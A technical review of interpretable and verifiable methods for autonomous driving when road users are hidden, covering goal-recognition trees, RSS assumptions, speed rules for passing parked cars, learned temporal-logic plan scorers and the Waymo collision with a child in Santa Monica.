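Each answer in a tree carries a weight, which is the value after the answer divided by the value before it. This path comes from the tree for leaving a roundabout at a given exit:

| Answer | Weight | Value so far |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.5 |
| The path to the exit is shorter than 84.73 m | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| The car points more than 0.61 radians (35°) to the right in its lane | 0.05 | 0.033 |
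| The path to the exit is longer than 35.05 m | 0.01 | 0.00033 |

The car is within 85 metres of the exit, which makes the exit somewhat more likely. But the sharp angle to the right makes it much less likely, because the car is still more than 35 metres away and is probably leaving somewhere else. If the other candidates' values added up to 0.3, this exit would have a probability of about 0.1 per cent.

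This explanation is faithful to the guess, since it lists every step that produced the number. The individual weights need more careful interpretation, because each depends on the questions before it. The angle's weight of 0.05 applies to cars within 85 metres of the exit and might be quite different if the question about the angle came first. The path also doesn't explain how the ego vehicle uses the guess, which a separate planner determines.

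### Accuracy and speed

The data come from drone videos of real traffic at three junctions and eight roundabouts, in the inD, rounD and OpenDD datasets. The program treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle and calculated what was hidden from it. The calculation uses a flat map and ignores height, so a low car blocks the view as completely as a building.

In the main test, the researchers trained and tested on different recordings from the same three junctions and one roundabout. They plotted the average probability that each method assigned to the true exit but did not include a table of exact figures.

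| Method | Treatment of hidden measurements | Result compared with OGRIT |
|---|---|---|
| OGRIT with nothing hidden | has all of them | close, as an upper bound |
| GRIT | leaves out every feature that could ever be missing | worse at all four sites |
| Inverse planning | fills gaps in a car's path with the best plan | worse at three sites |
| LSTM, a recurrent neural network | enters −1 | best overall |

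The comparison with GRIT is limited evidence that OGRIT copes with occlusion, because speed and acceleration can be missing and GRIT therefore had to do without them even when the car was in full view. The comparison with the all-seeing version is better evidence, although it could also mean that the hidden measurements seldom mattered. Those measurements did matter at the roundabout, where OGRIT gained most over GRIT. Drivers there rarely leave by the road they came from, so the exit number is useful when it is available.

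In another test, the researchers trained on the OpenDD roundabouts and tested on the rounD roundabout. OGRIT did much better than inverse planning but less well than the neural network. For this test they gave OGRIT only one feature, the angle between the car and the exit, which is never missing. The result therefore supports using simple trees at new sites, but it does not show how well OGRIT handles missing features there.

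OGRIT took 26 milliseconds on average, compared with 4.9 for GRIT. It spends the extra time finding hidden areas and missing features, but is still fast enough to use while driving.

### What the solver proved

The word "verifiable" in the title refers to proofs about the trees. The researchers translate a tree into logical statements and add the opposite of the property they want to prove. Z3, a program that checks whether logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once, then searches for feature values that satisfy all the statements. If there are none, the property holds for every input, including those absent from the recordings. Otherwise, Z3 returns a counterexample.

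| Property checked for OGRIT | Result |
|---|---|
| With two candidates, straight on and exit left, hiding the oncoming lane never makes the program more certain | proved |
| For a stopped car pointing straight ahead, "enter right" is more probable if the oncoming lane is hidden than if it is visibly empty | failed |
| At 50 m from an exit and an angle of zero, knowing that the exit leads back to where the car came from never raises its value | proved |

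In the counterexample to the failed property, there is another stopped car 8.5 metres ahead. That car is a good reason to stop even if the oncoming lane is empty, so the researchers' expectation was wrong and the tree's output was reasonable. The printed formula for this check reverses the inequality in the written description, probably because of a misprint, since the counterexample fits the description.

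The earlier GRIT checks covered more trees. Brewitt and colleagues proved for 43 of 47 trees that being in the correct lane for an exit never lowers that exit's value. For 44 of 47, they proved that when an oncoming vehicle is in a stopped car's way, it never lowers the value of the exit across the oncoming vehicle's lane. A check took about 65 milliseconds per tree.

One of their failed checks also shows that a proof depends on which inputs the check allows. They expected a car in the straight-on lane to get "straight on" as its most probable goal. Z3 found a counterexample in which the car was 78 metres from that goal and angled slightly left, with a speed of zero and an acceleration of −1. The tree values were 0.049 for straight on and 0.924 for left, and the final probability of straight on was 20 per cent. A stationary car can't slow down, but the check didn't exclude this combination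 of speed and acceleration.

The researchers then proved that this probability is always above 20 per cent for a car in that lane. The bound depends on how common each exit was in the training data. If GRIT started with equal probabilities for the two exits, as OGRIT does, it would give the same car only 5 per cent. A proof about the tree also doesn't make its guesses correct, since a driver in the straight-on lane can still turn left.

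### The current moment and the time window

The neural network may have been more accurate because it received each car's whole history. OGRIT uses only current values, apart from the change of heading over the last second and the exit number. Suppose a driver stopped on an empty road three seconds ago, perhaps to look for a turning, and has just moved off. An STL rule could include that stop by using "eventually" over the last five seconds, but OGRIT's tree would treat the car like any other slow car. OGRIT's guesses can also jump from one second to the next, because it calculates each one from scratch.

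In return, the tree gives an answer as soon as a car comes into view, and that answer doesn't depend on when a recording began. Gaps in the history also cause fewer problems. If a van hides the car for two of the last five seconds, nobody can confirm a rule that requires a condition to hold "always" over that window. The solver's task is also simpler because it handles one set of values instead of one for every time step.

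*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) describes a method that keeps some history without using windows. It tracks the probabilities that a motorway driver will stay in lane, move left or move right, and updates them with each new measurement, so its prediction flips less often. If a measurement is missing, one version of the method averages over the values it could have had instead of taking a separate branch. The researchers also calibrate the probabilities, so that events given a 70 per cent chance should happen about 70 per cent of the time. However, they removed measurements at random, whereas a building hides the same stretch of road for as long as the ego vehicle is behind it.

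### A road user who was never seen

OGRIT's missing features all help predict which exit a car visible to the ego vehicle will take. A hidden oncoming lane may change what OGRIT infers from that car's stop, but OGRIT never gives a probability that the lane is occupied. None of its listed features concerns pedestrians. It also uses only the ego vehicle's view, so it can't account for a driver who slows down at a corner that is blind for them but not for the ego vehicle.

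A road user who was visible and then disappears from view is an intermediate case. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) keeps an estimate of such a road user in the scene that the planner receives. In one of the paper's examples, a comparison system dropped a hidden road user and planned a path across the road user's eventual path. BeyondSight's plan left more room.

Recent work relies on neural networks to predict road users who were never visible. In *Don't double it*, Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) place points 1.5 metres apart in hidden areas and predict whether each holds a car, a bicycle, a pedestrian or nothing, based partly on how visible traffic moves. Their forecasts on Waymo recordings were more accurate than the previous system's, but the network doesn't produce human-readable rules.

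Knowing that a hidden vehicle made a visible car stop may not be enough to decide what to do. In one scenario from *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), a car on the main road stops for a long time, and the ego vehicle infers that a vehicle behind a building is blocking the car's path. The ego vehicle then turns through the gap in front of the stopped car. In Hanna and colleagues' example, the hidden vehicle is approaching, and using the gap could cause a collision. "It stopped because of a hidden vehicle" would be true in both cases, so a useful explanation also has to include whether the hidden vehicle is moving.

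## Speed rules for a child who may be behind a parked car

To infer a hidden pedestrian, the ego vehicle needs evidence, such as another car braking, and often there is none. A child may be standing behind a parked car on a street with no other traffic, and until she steps out, the ego vehicle's measurements are the same as if nobody were there. A rule for this situation can use only the parked car, the road layout and the vehicle's own speed, because those are all the vehicle can measure. The rule has to be a safety requirement that limits how fast the vehicle drives past a place where someone might be.

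### Which hidden road users a driver may disregard

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For any two road users, RSS defines a safe distance and a proper response, usually braking, when the distance becomes unsafe. But a driver can't respond to someone out of sight, and the danger may begin before the "exposure time", the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight.

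One remedy is to assume the worst about every hidden place. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this with the example of a driver who wants to join a main road beside a building. A car hidden behind the building could be coming fast enough to make even a careful exit dangerous, so a driver who assumed the worst could never join the road.

RSS therefore defines "unreasonable" situations, which a driver may assume will not happen. One definition concerns speed. Suppose two vehicles first see each other at time t, when they are already dangerously close, and the danger began at an earlier time t_b. For each vehicle, take the average speed between t_b and t, both along its route and sideways. The situation is unreasonable if any of these averages is outside its permitted range:

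lower limit ≤ average speed ≤ upper limit

Each vehicle has four such limits, two for each direction. They can depend on location on the map, who has priority and other conditions. The paper gives no values for them and proposes that regulators help set the parameters of RSS.

A situation is also unreasonable if it could arise only if someone broke the RSS rules. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop, and motorway drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS allows this because drivers can assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it.

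Apart from these exceptions, a driver must allow for a road user in any hidden position, moving at any possible speed. Drivers must also avoid surprising others, for example by driving out fast from behind a building.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the ego vehicle to assume that a child behind a parked car will not cut in front of it. This amounts to a low upper limit on her sideways speed, so the vehicle doesn't have to slow down. Once she is visible, the vehicle must respond properly, but if it does and still hits her, it is not responsible under RSS.

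A higher limit on her speed would give a very different rule. Suppose there are 1.5 metres between the side of the parked car and the ego vehicle's path, and the child steps out at speed u. She enters the path 1.5/u seconds after becoming visible. The ego vehicle, travelling at speed v, can either stop before it reaches her or pass before she enters its path. If it reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, at least one of these is always possible when

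0.5v + v²/16 ≤ 1.5v/u, or v ≤ 16 × (1.5/u − 0.5)

| Assumed speed of the child | Highest speed for the ego vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s (slow walk) | 16 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 1.5 m/s (brisk walk) | 8 m/s (29 km/h) |
| 2 m/s (jog) | 4 m/s (14 km/h) |
| 2.5 m/s (run) | 1.6 m/s (6 km/h) |
| 3 m/s (faster run) | 0 |

Even these speeds only protect the child from being hit by the front of the vehicle, and she could still run into its side. Whoever decides how fast a hidden child can reasonably move effectively sets the vehicle's speed limit. Plausible assumptions about the child give limits ranging from a standstill to above the usual city limit.

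Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions can occur if all road users follow RSS. When two road users can't see each other, the proof assumes that whatever blocks their view is also a road user and responds properly to both. A building or an empty parked car can't respond, and a young child can't be expected to know the rules, so the proof gives little assurance in this case.

### A rule with numbers

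Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, needed examples of good driving past parked vehicles in order to train driving models. They generated the examples with a hand-written "expert" that follows these steps:

1. Slow down at 2 metres per second squared to reach 4 metres per second before the front bumper is level with the near end of the parked vehicle, then hold that speed.
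2. If a pedestrian appears, keep going for a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brake steadily, at up to 8 metres per second squared, to stop 1 metre short.
3. Wait until the pedestrian is 1.5 metres past the middle of the vehicle's route, wait another half second, and accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared.

Even if nobody appears, the expert slows to 4 metres per second and holds that speed until it has passed the place where a pedestrian could have crossed.

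The first two steps can be written as an STL rule for a drive of T steps, with ten steps per second:

always(0–T) (past or speed² ≤ 16 + 4d)

and always(0–T) (not ahead or eventually(0–5) (braking ≥ needed or speed ≤ 0.1))

and always(0–T) (not ahead or gap ≥ 1)

Here d is the distance from the ego vehicle to the near end of the parked vehicle, or zero when the ego vehicle is alongside it. "Past" is true once the ego vehicle has passed the place where a child might cross. "Ahead" is true while a visible pedestrian has not yet cleared the ego vehicle's path, and "gap" is the distance to that pedestrian. "Needed" is the braking that would stop the ego vehicle 1 metre short of the pedestrian, up to the maximum of 8.

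The first clause comes from the gentle braking in step 1. Slowing from v to 4 metres per second at that rate takes (v² − 16)/4 metres, so a vehicle at 8 metres per second must start braking 12 metres before the parked car. When the vehicle is alongside the parked car, d is zero and the clause becomes "speed ≤ 4".

This clause doesn't mention a pedestrian, so a monitor can check it on every drive past a parked vehicle. The other two clauses are automatically true when nobody appears, so those drives test the vehicle's caution but not its reaction.

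### How one threshold trades delay against harm

With the expert's reaction time and maximum braking, the distance needed to stop from speed v is

0.5v + v²/16

This gives a stopping distance of 2 + 1 = 3 metres from 4 metres per second, and 4 + 4 = 8 metres from 8 metres per second. The table shows what happens if a child steps out 5 metres ahead. It also shows the time lost by slowing from 10 metres per second (36 km/h) to pass one 6.5-metre vehicle and speeding up again, using the expert's rates.

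| Passing speed | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the child | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.3 m | 10 m/s | 0 s |
| 8 m/s | 8 m | 6.9 m/s | 0.4 s |
| 6 m/s | 5.3 m | 2 m/s | 1.4 s |
| 4 m/s | 3 m | stops in time | 3.1 s |

Slowing to 8 metres per second helps less than it might seem, because the vehicle covers 4 of the 5 metres before it begins to brake. Slowing further to 6 adds one more second and removes most of the remaining speed at impact. On a street with an unbroken 200-metre row of parked cars, a limit of 4 would lengthen the drive from 20 seconds to 50, plus a little for changing speed. A city that applied the limit to every parked car would slow most of its residential traffic to a fast runner's pace, about 14 km/h.

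The expert doesn't guarantee safety either. If a child appears less than 3 metres ahead, a vehicle travelling at 4 metres per second will still hit her. Luo and colleagues measure the difficulty of an encounter by the time s that the vehicle would take to reach the pedestrian at that speed. The vehicle has 4s metres, of which the reaction takes 2 and the safety margin 1, so it must brake at

4² / (2 × (4s − 3)) = 8/(4s − 3)

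Their tests range from 1.1 seconds, which requires braking at 5.7 metres per second squared, to 2 seconds, which requires 1.6. At 1 second the required braking reaches the maximum of 8. The tests therefore include only encounters the expert can handle, so they can't show whether 4 metres per second is slow enough.

### What the models learned from the expert

Luo and colleagues used the expert to train vision-language-action models, which plan a path from camera images and a driving instruction. They inserted parked vehicles and pedestrians into reconstructions of real streets. For each encounter, they made a control scene with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. After each round of training, they generated more of the encounters the model still failed.

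| ReCogDrive, one of the models | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Planned paths that avoid the pedestrian | 39.0% | 76.5% |
| Plans that slow to about 4 m/s before the parked vehicle | 29.7% | 63.1% |
| Plans that brake more once the pedestrian appears | 4.5% | 18.5% |

The model learned to slow down in advance much better than it learned to react. But the expert's rule still describes the model poorly, because the statement "It slows to about 4 metres per second beside parked vehicles" would be false for more than a third of the plans that the researchers checked.

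Without the control scenes, an earlier version of ReCogDrive avoided the pedestrian in 94.4 per cent of planned paths instead of 75.1 per cent. But it braked everywhere, so where there was no pedestrian, its planned progress fell from 66.9 to 22.4 per cent of the expert's. Judged on collisions alone, the version without control scenes would have looked better.

The researchers also tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, and the trained version in the table did so in four of five. The trained model was travelling at a median of 2.87 metres per second when the dummy appeared, compared with 3.98 for the original, and neither model brought the car to a full stop. Five trials per model are too few to measure the improvement, but the results fit the simulated finding that the benefit comes mainly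 from approaching slowly.

### Limiting the probability of a collision instead of the speed

The rule in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of getting past the hidden area without a collision to stay above 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the designer accepts. The speed therefore varies with the assumptions made about the pedestrians.

They tested the method in CARLA, with a parked truck hiding pedestrians who step out at random times and walk at 1 metre per second. Before the test, a program simulated many ten-second drives from each combination of position and speed. The share that ended safely gave a table of safety probabilities. While driving, the controller looks up the current probability Ψ. If it is too low, the controller makes the smallest change to the planned acceleration that satisfies

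rate of change of Ψ ≥ 0.2 × (1 − ε − Ψ)

For example, if ε is 0.1 and Ψ has dropped to 0.85, the controller must choose an acceleration that raises Ψ by at least 0.01 per second. This usually means slowing down when the car is far from the truck, but when the car is close, the safest choice may be to speed up and get past.

The table gives the share of safe runs out of 50 and the travel time, for three starting distances and speeds. The required safety was 90, 95 and 90 per cent.

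| Controller | 180 m, 2 m/s | 120 m, 6 m/s | 60 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes at any hidden risk | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stops at the crossing | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| Keeps to a set speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |
| TransFuser, a learned policy | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |

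The probability limit was about as safe as braking at any hidden risk, and it saved between 8 and 29 seconds. But 50 runs are a weak test of the guarantee, because one collision in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9 per cent, and the second setting allowed only 5 per cent.

The method suits a place where pedestrians keep appearing, as they did in the simulation. On an ordinary street, a child might step out in 1 of 10,000 passes. The probability of a collision would then be at most 0.0001 at any speed, so an ε of 0.05 would let the car drive past without slowing. To produce any caution, ε would have to be below 0.0001, and the designer would need an estimate of how often children step out that is accurate at that scale. A fixed limit of 4 metres per second doesn't need that estimate, but it delays the car as much beside a warehouse as outside a school.

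### Changing the moment when the child appears

A speed rule matters most when the driver can't avoid the collision after the child becomes visible. *OnCue* (Ma, Song et al., 2026) presents a test generator that separates these cases from the rest. It inserts a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle into recorded traffic and controls when the road user becomes visible and when it would hit a reference car. The time between the two is the reaction window.

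For each encounter, a program searches a library of 1,316 manoeuvres that combine braking, accelerating and swerving. An encounter is "reactive" if at least one manoeuvre avoids the collision after the road user appears. It is "anticipatory" if the search finds a safe manoeuvre only when the car could have seen the road user earlier. Ma and colleagues ran five planners on 61 anticipatory encounters with pedestrians. They also measured how far each planner drove in four seconds with the pedestrian removed.

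| Planner | Collisions | Collisions if it can see through obstacles | Distance in 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic car-following | 100% | 7.2% | 40.9 m |
| Car-following, slower throughout | 11.6% | 3.1% | 23.9 m |
| Car-following with imagined hidden road users | 23.7% | 7.2% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed, which compares several possible paths | 83.8% | 53.5% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver, a learned planner | 73.9% | 73.9% | 45.6 m |

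The basic planner shares its settings with the reference car, so its 100 per cent result largely follows from how the researchers selected the tests. Comparing the two cautious planners is more informative. The planner that drove slower everywhere had fewer collisions and made more progress than the one that imagined hidden road users. This is evidence against elaborate reasoning about hidden places, at least in this form. But a slow car may also avoid a pedestrian by arriving late. On a stricter measure that excludes late arrivals, the two cautious planners succeeded in only 6.1 and 9.9 per cent of the tests.

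Testing with only a short reaction window can also make a planner look safer than it is. When the reaction window for cyclists grew from one second to three, PDM-Closed's collision rate fell from 59.1 to 5.5 per cent, but LatentDriver's rose. In 29 situations, LatentDriver avoided the cyclist with the short window and hit the cyclist with the long one. With the short window, it seems to have been driving fast enough to get past first.

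### Why uneventful drives don't teach caution

The expert chose 4 metres per second, but it would be useful to learn the number from recordings instead. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 passes of parked vans at speeds between 4 and 11 metres per second, and a child steps out close to the car an average of once in 10,000 passes. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the recordings shows a child stepping out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that counting the miles a car has driven is not enough to establish its safety.

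If the child never appears, all 10,000 drives end well. A program that looks for the tightest rule satisfied by every example, as TeLEx does, would set the threshold at 11 metres per second, the speed of the fastest driver. A program that learns to separate good drives from bad ones would have no bad ones to learn from. Drives at 4 metres per second end the same way as drives at 11, so the recordings contain no information about which speed is safe.

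A single collision would hardly help. If it happened at 9 metres per second, a rule with a threshold just below 9 would reject that drive, but also every uneventful drive at 9 or more. A rule that accepts every drive would still have the lowest misclassification rate, with one error in 10,000.

Neural networks have the same difficulty. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* argues that a policy can't learn a direct link from hazards to safe actions if the hazards aren't visible in its data. Ma and colleagues provide some experimental support. When they trained LatentDriver further on ordinary recordings alone, it hit the hidden road user in 78.4 per cent of 484 reactive tests. When half of the training data were safe manoeuvres from generated encounters, the figure dropped to 23.7 per cent. But the planner then drove 58.4 metres in eight seconds instead of 71.1, and touched other road users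 in 4.6 per cent of all tests instead of 0.4. Because the tests were reactive, they show only that the planner got better at avoiding hazards that were already visible, which is easier than slowing down for one that isn't.

Generated encounters supply the missing failures, but someone has to decide how often children step out, how fast they move, and how close they are to the car, and the learned speed depends on those decisions. If half of all parked vans in the training data hide a running child, the policy will probably learn to drive very slowly past parked vans.

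Other data can still help fill in the template "always (not beside a parked vehicle or speed ≤ c)". Track tests measure how quickly a car reacts and brakes. A camera above the street can record how often children step out between parked cars and how fast they move, including when no car is coming. An engineer can use these measurements to calculate the risk at each value of c. People then have to choose c by judging how much delay is acceptable for a given reduction in risk.

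### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 2026), five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour (7.6 metres per second). It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

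The speed limit was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone ended about 12 metres before the collision site. It was daylight and the road was dry. The NTSB account doesn't include the speed at impact or the distance at which the girl became visible. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles per hour (2.7 metres per second) before contact.

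The car was travelling at almost twice the speed that Luo and colleagues' expert would have allowed. If Waymo's figure is right, we can estimate whether the lower speed would have prevented the collision. Braking from 7.6 to 2.7 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared takes 3.2 metres. If the car took half a second to react, as the expert does, it would have covered another 3.8 metres first, so the girl would have become visible about 7 metres ahead. From 4 metres per second, the expert stops in 3 metres, including its reaction time, which is well short of her. Even if the Waymo car reacted instantly, she must have been at least 3.2 metres away, so the expert would still have stopped just in time. This assumes that the car braked no harder than 8 metres per second squared and that she would have appeared at the same distance from a slower car.

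The point of impact fits the longer estimate. The girl came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. At 2.8 metres per second, the speed of the fastest pedestrians in Luo and colleagues' tests, she would have covered about 3 metres in the 1.1 seconds of reaction (0.5 seconds) and braking (0.6 seconds). That is enough to cross a one-metre gap and then the width of the car.

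Taken literally, though, the expert's rule would not have applied, because it concerns vehicles parked near the kerb and these were waiting in a traffic lane. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the US road safety regulator's own investigation, instead describes a double-parked SUV. Whether a rule about "parked vehicles" applied would therefore depend on how the software classified a stationary car. A rule about "any stationary vehicle that could hide a child" would avoid this problem, but it would also slow the autonomous car beside every queue at a traffic light.

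Under the 2017 version of RSS, the car could assume that no hidden child would cut in front of it, so 17 miles per hour was acceptable as long as the car responded properly once the girl appeared. Waymo's defence also focuses on the response. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports the company's estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. That comparison does not address whether the car should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

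NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in that earlier decision, given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the presence of children. RSS could account for these circumstances by assuming a higher maximum speed for a hidden child near schools at certain hours. In the example with 1.5 metres of clearance, a maximum set at jogging speed would have slowed the car to 4 metres per second. If the queue was about 30 metres long, passing it at that speed would have taken about 3.5 seconds longer.

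## Rules learned from human driving and used to drive

Luo and colleagues trained a neural network on a hand-written rule for passing parked vehicles, but the network followed the rule in only 63 per cent of its plans. A rule describes a car's driving more reliably if the software evaluates it at every decision. A system from Purdue University in Indiana uses learned rules this way to choose among possible plans, and one from the University of Waterloo in Canada does so to choose manoeuvres.

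### Choosing among candidate plans

In many driving systems, a proposer generates several candidate plans, each a path with speeds, and a scorer picks the best. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) keeps existing proposers and learns the scorer from nuPlan, a collection of recorded human drives with a simulator for testing planners. The scorer compares 15 candidates 20 times a second.

The building blocks are 83 conditions, each of which returns a number between −1 and 1 that is positive if the condition is true. Sixty-three describe the situation, such as whether the car is approaching a stop sign, and 20 describe the plan, such as whether its acceleration is comfortable. The researchers designed these conditions with help from a language model and checked them by hand. Training sets their thresholds and connects them through three kinds of layers:

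1. A temporal layer puts "always" or "eventually" in front of each condition, or leaves it alone. There are two such layers, so "eventually always" is possible.
2. A propositional layer forms every possible pair of conditions, 3,403 in all, and joins each pair with "and" or "or". It can also put "not" in front of either condition.
3. An aggregation layer joins the pairs into one formula with "and" or "or".

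During training, each choice is a weighted mixture, such as 70 per cent "always" and 30 per cent "eventually", so the program can adjust it gradually. After training, it keeps the option with the largest weight, removes redundant parts and rewrites each "not A, or B" as "if A, then B". The language has no numbered time windows, so "always" covers the whole sequence that the scorer evaluates.

Xiong and colleagues try to prove that one propositional layer can express any rule of the form "if all these conditions hold, do this". But their proof pairs each condition with the action and joins the pairs with "and", which gives a rule that applies when any one of the conditions holds. Joining the pairs with "or" gives the intended rule. For example, if the intended rule is "slow down if it is raining and a pedestrian is near", the rule in the proof would also make the car slow down when only one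 of those conditions holds.

### Learning from correct driving only

The nuPlan drives contain almost no bad driving. If a program is trained only to give human drives high scores, it can learn a formula such as "the speed is safe or the speed is not safe", which every drive satisfies. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using their policy's own drives as examples of bad driving. Xiong and colleagues instead make the rules stricter throughout training.

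After each training step, the program adjusts every threshold slightly to lower the scores of the human drives and increases the weight of "and" in the aggregation layer. For a lane change, these adjustments favour "in lane and at a safe distance" over "in lane or at a safe distance", which would accept too much. If the human drives strongly support a looser threshold or an "or", the ordinary training step outweighs the adjustments.

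The researchers varied the pressure on the thresholds in scenes where the car follows another vehicle:

| Change per step | Share of learned rules that are trivial | Training rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11 |
| 0.0000001 | 90% | 13 |
| 0.000001 | 40% | 24 |
| 0.00001 (chosen) | 0% | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 99 |

The pressure on "and" was just as necessary, since removing it also made every rule trivial. However, the final thresholds depend partly on how much pressure the researchers apply, and the absence of trivial rules doesn't show that they chose the right amount. Stronger pressure might have produced stricter rules that were also non-trivial.

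The thresholds for comfortable acceleration can be roughly checked against an earlier user study that measured what passengers find comfortable. The values are presumably in metres per second squared.

| | Speeding up | Braking | To the left | To the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User study | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Learned, average of five runs | 1.1 | 1.045 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation over the runs | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

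The averages are 3 to 11 per cent below the study's values. The threshold for acceleration to the right varies so much that a single run could easily give 0.5 or 1.4. Xiong and colleagues attribute the variation to differences between cities, such as narrow streets in Boston and boulevards in Las Vegas. But if all five runs used the same recordings, they all included the same cities. In that case, the variation more likely means that the data don't determine this threshold.

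### Three of the learned rules

Xiong and colleagues printed three rules that their program found in almost every run:

| Rule as printed, in words | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True → always in drivable area | The plan must never leave the road surface meant for driving |
| Always safe time to collision → always comfortable | If no collision is near at any point, the plan must not brake, accelerate or turn sharply |
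| Not within speed limit → eventually overtaking | A plan that exceeds the speed limit must overtake someone |

The rule about speeding describes what the recorded drivers did, but traffic law often makes no exception for overtaking. The rule also sets no upper limit, so a plan to overtake at 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone satisfies it. In scenes where overtaking is rare, the program sometimes learned a plain speed limit instead.

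The comfort rule may reject hard braking in an emergency, although it seems to permit it. The rule applies only when the time to collision, meaning the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed its motion, is safe. Suppose the car ahead brakes suddenly and the scorer calculates the time to collision from the candidate plan. The rule then rejects a plan that brakes hard enough to keep that time safe, because the braking is uncomfortable, but does not apply to a plan that brakes too gently.

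The score of "if A, then B" is the larger of B's value and the negative of A's value. The table uses the learned braking threshold of 1.045 and invented values for the time to collision. It also adds a rule, "always safe time to collision".

| Plan | Time-to-collision value | Comfort value | Score on the comfort rule | Score on the additional rule | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 0.5 m/s² | −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
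| Brakes at 3 m/s² | 0.3 | −0.96 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The dangerous plan wins under the comfort rule alone. When both rules are joined by "and", the hard-braking plan wins by only 0.1. The full set of 124 rules may handle this case well, but no one could tell that from the comfort rule alone.

### Scores in the simulator

The researchers tested the rules in closed loop, where the simulator carries out the chosen plan and the next decision starts from the result. Other road users either repeat their recorded movements or react according to a simple car-following model. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, obedience to traffic rules, progress and comfort. All the scorers in the table received candidate plans from a planner called PDM. The rules are compared with PDM's own hand-written scoring rules and with a neural network that scores plans.

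| Scenes | Other road users | Hand-written rules | Neural scorer | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | recorded | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| All | reactive | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Near pedestrians or cyclists | recorded | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Near pedestrians or cyclists | reactive | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Standard test set (Val14) | recorded | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Standard test set (Val14) | reactive | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

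The learned rules clearly beat the neural scorer, but they beat the hand-written rules only slightly, and the hand-written rules do better near pedestrians and cyclists who react. With weaker proposers, the learned rules' lead over the hand-written rules grows to 0.03–0.06, perhaps because the scorer has more bad plans to reject. PDM is a strong comparison because many state-of-the-art learned planners still struggle to match its reliability in closed loop, according to *RAD-LAD* (2026).

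All these results depend on giving the scorer the recorded movements of other road users over the next four seconds, in both training and testing. A car on a street would have to predict those movements, and a wrong prediction could make the time to collision look safe when it isn't.

### A planner made of if-then rules

*A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2024) describes the Waterloo system, whose rules produce the decision instead of choosing from a list of plans. The system receives a symbolic description of the scene and returns one of seven manoeuvres, such as "follow leader" or "decelerate to halt". Separate software then plans a smooth path for the manoeuvre. The rules compare current values and have no time windows.

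The program decides in two layers. In the manoeuvre layer, every rule whose conditions hold yields a manoeuvre, and the program keeps the most conservative one according to a fixed ranking. The parameter layer then sets details such as where to stop.

In one of the researchers' examples, the car approaches an intersection at 35 kilometres per hour while a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. Three rules apply:

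| Condition | Proposed manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| None, so the rule always applies | Keep to the speed limit of 50 km/h |
| Approaching an intersection and the crosswalk is obstructed | Decelerate to halt at the end of the lane |
| Approaching an intersection and the road has a stop line | Decelerate to halt at the stop line |

Halting is more conservative than driving on, so the program discards the first row. The remaining rows all specify a halt, but at different places. A rule in the parameter layer selects the end of the lane only if no other rule has specified the stop line, so the car stops at the stop line.

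The pedestrian rule applied, but the car would have stopped even without the pedestrian, because the stop-line rule alone gives the same result. A list of the rules that applied therefore doesn't show what made a difference. An engineer can check whether an item in the scene mattered by deleting it and running the rules again, which takes a few milliseconds.

### Repairing rules from examples

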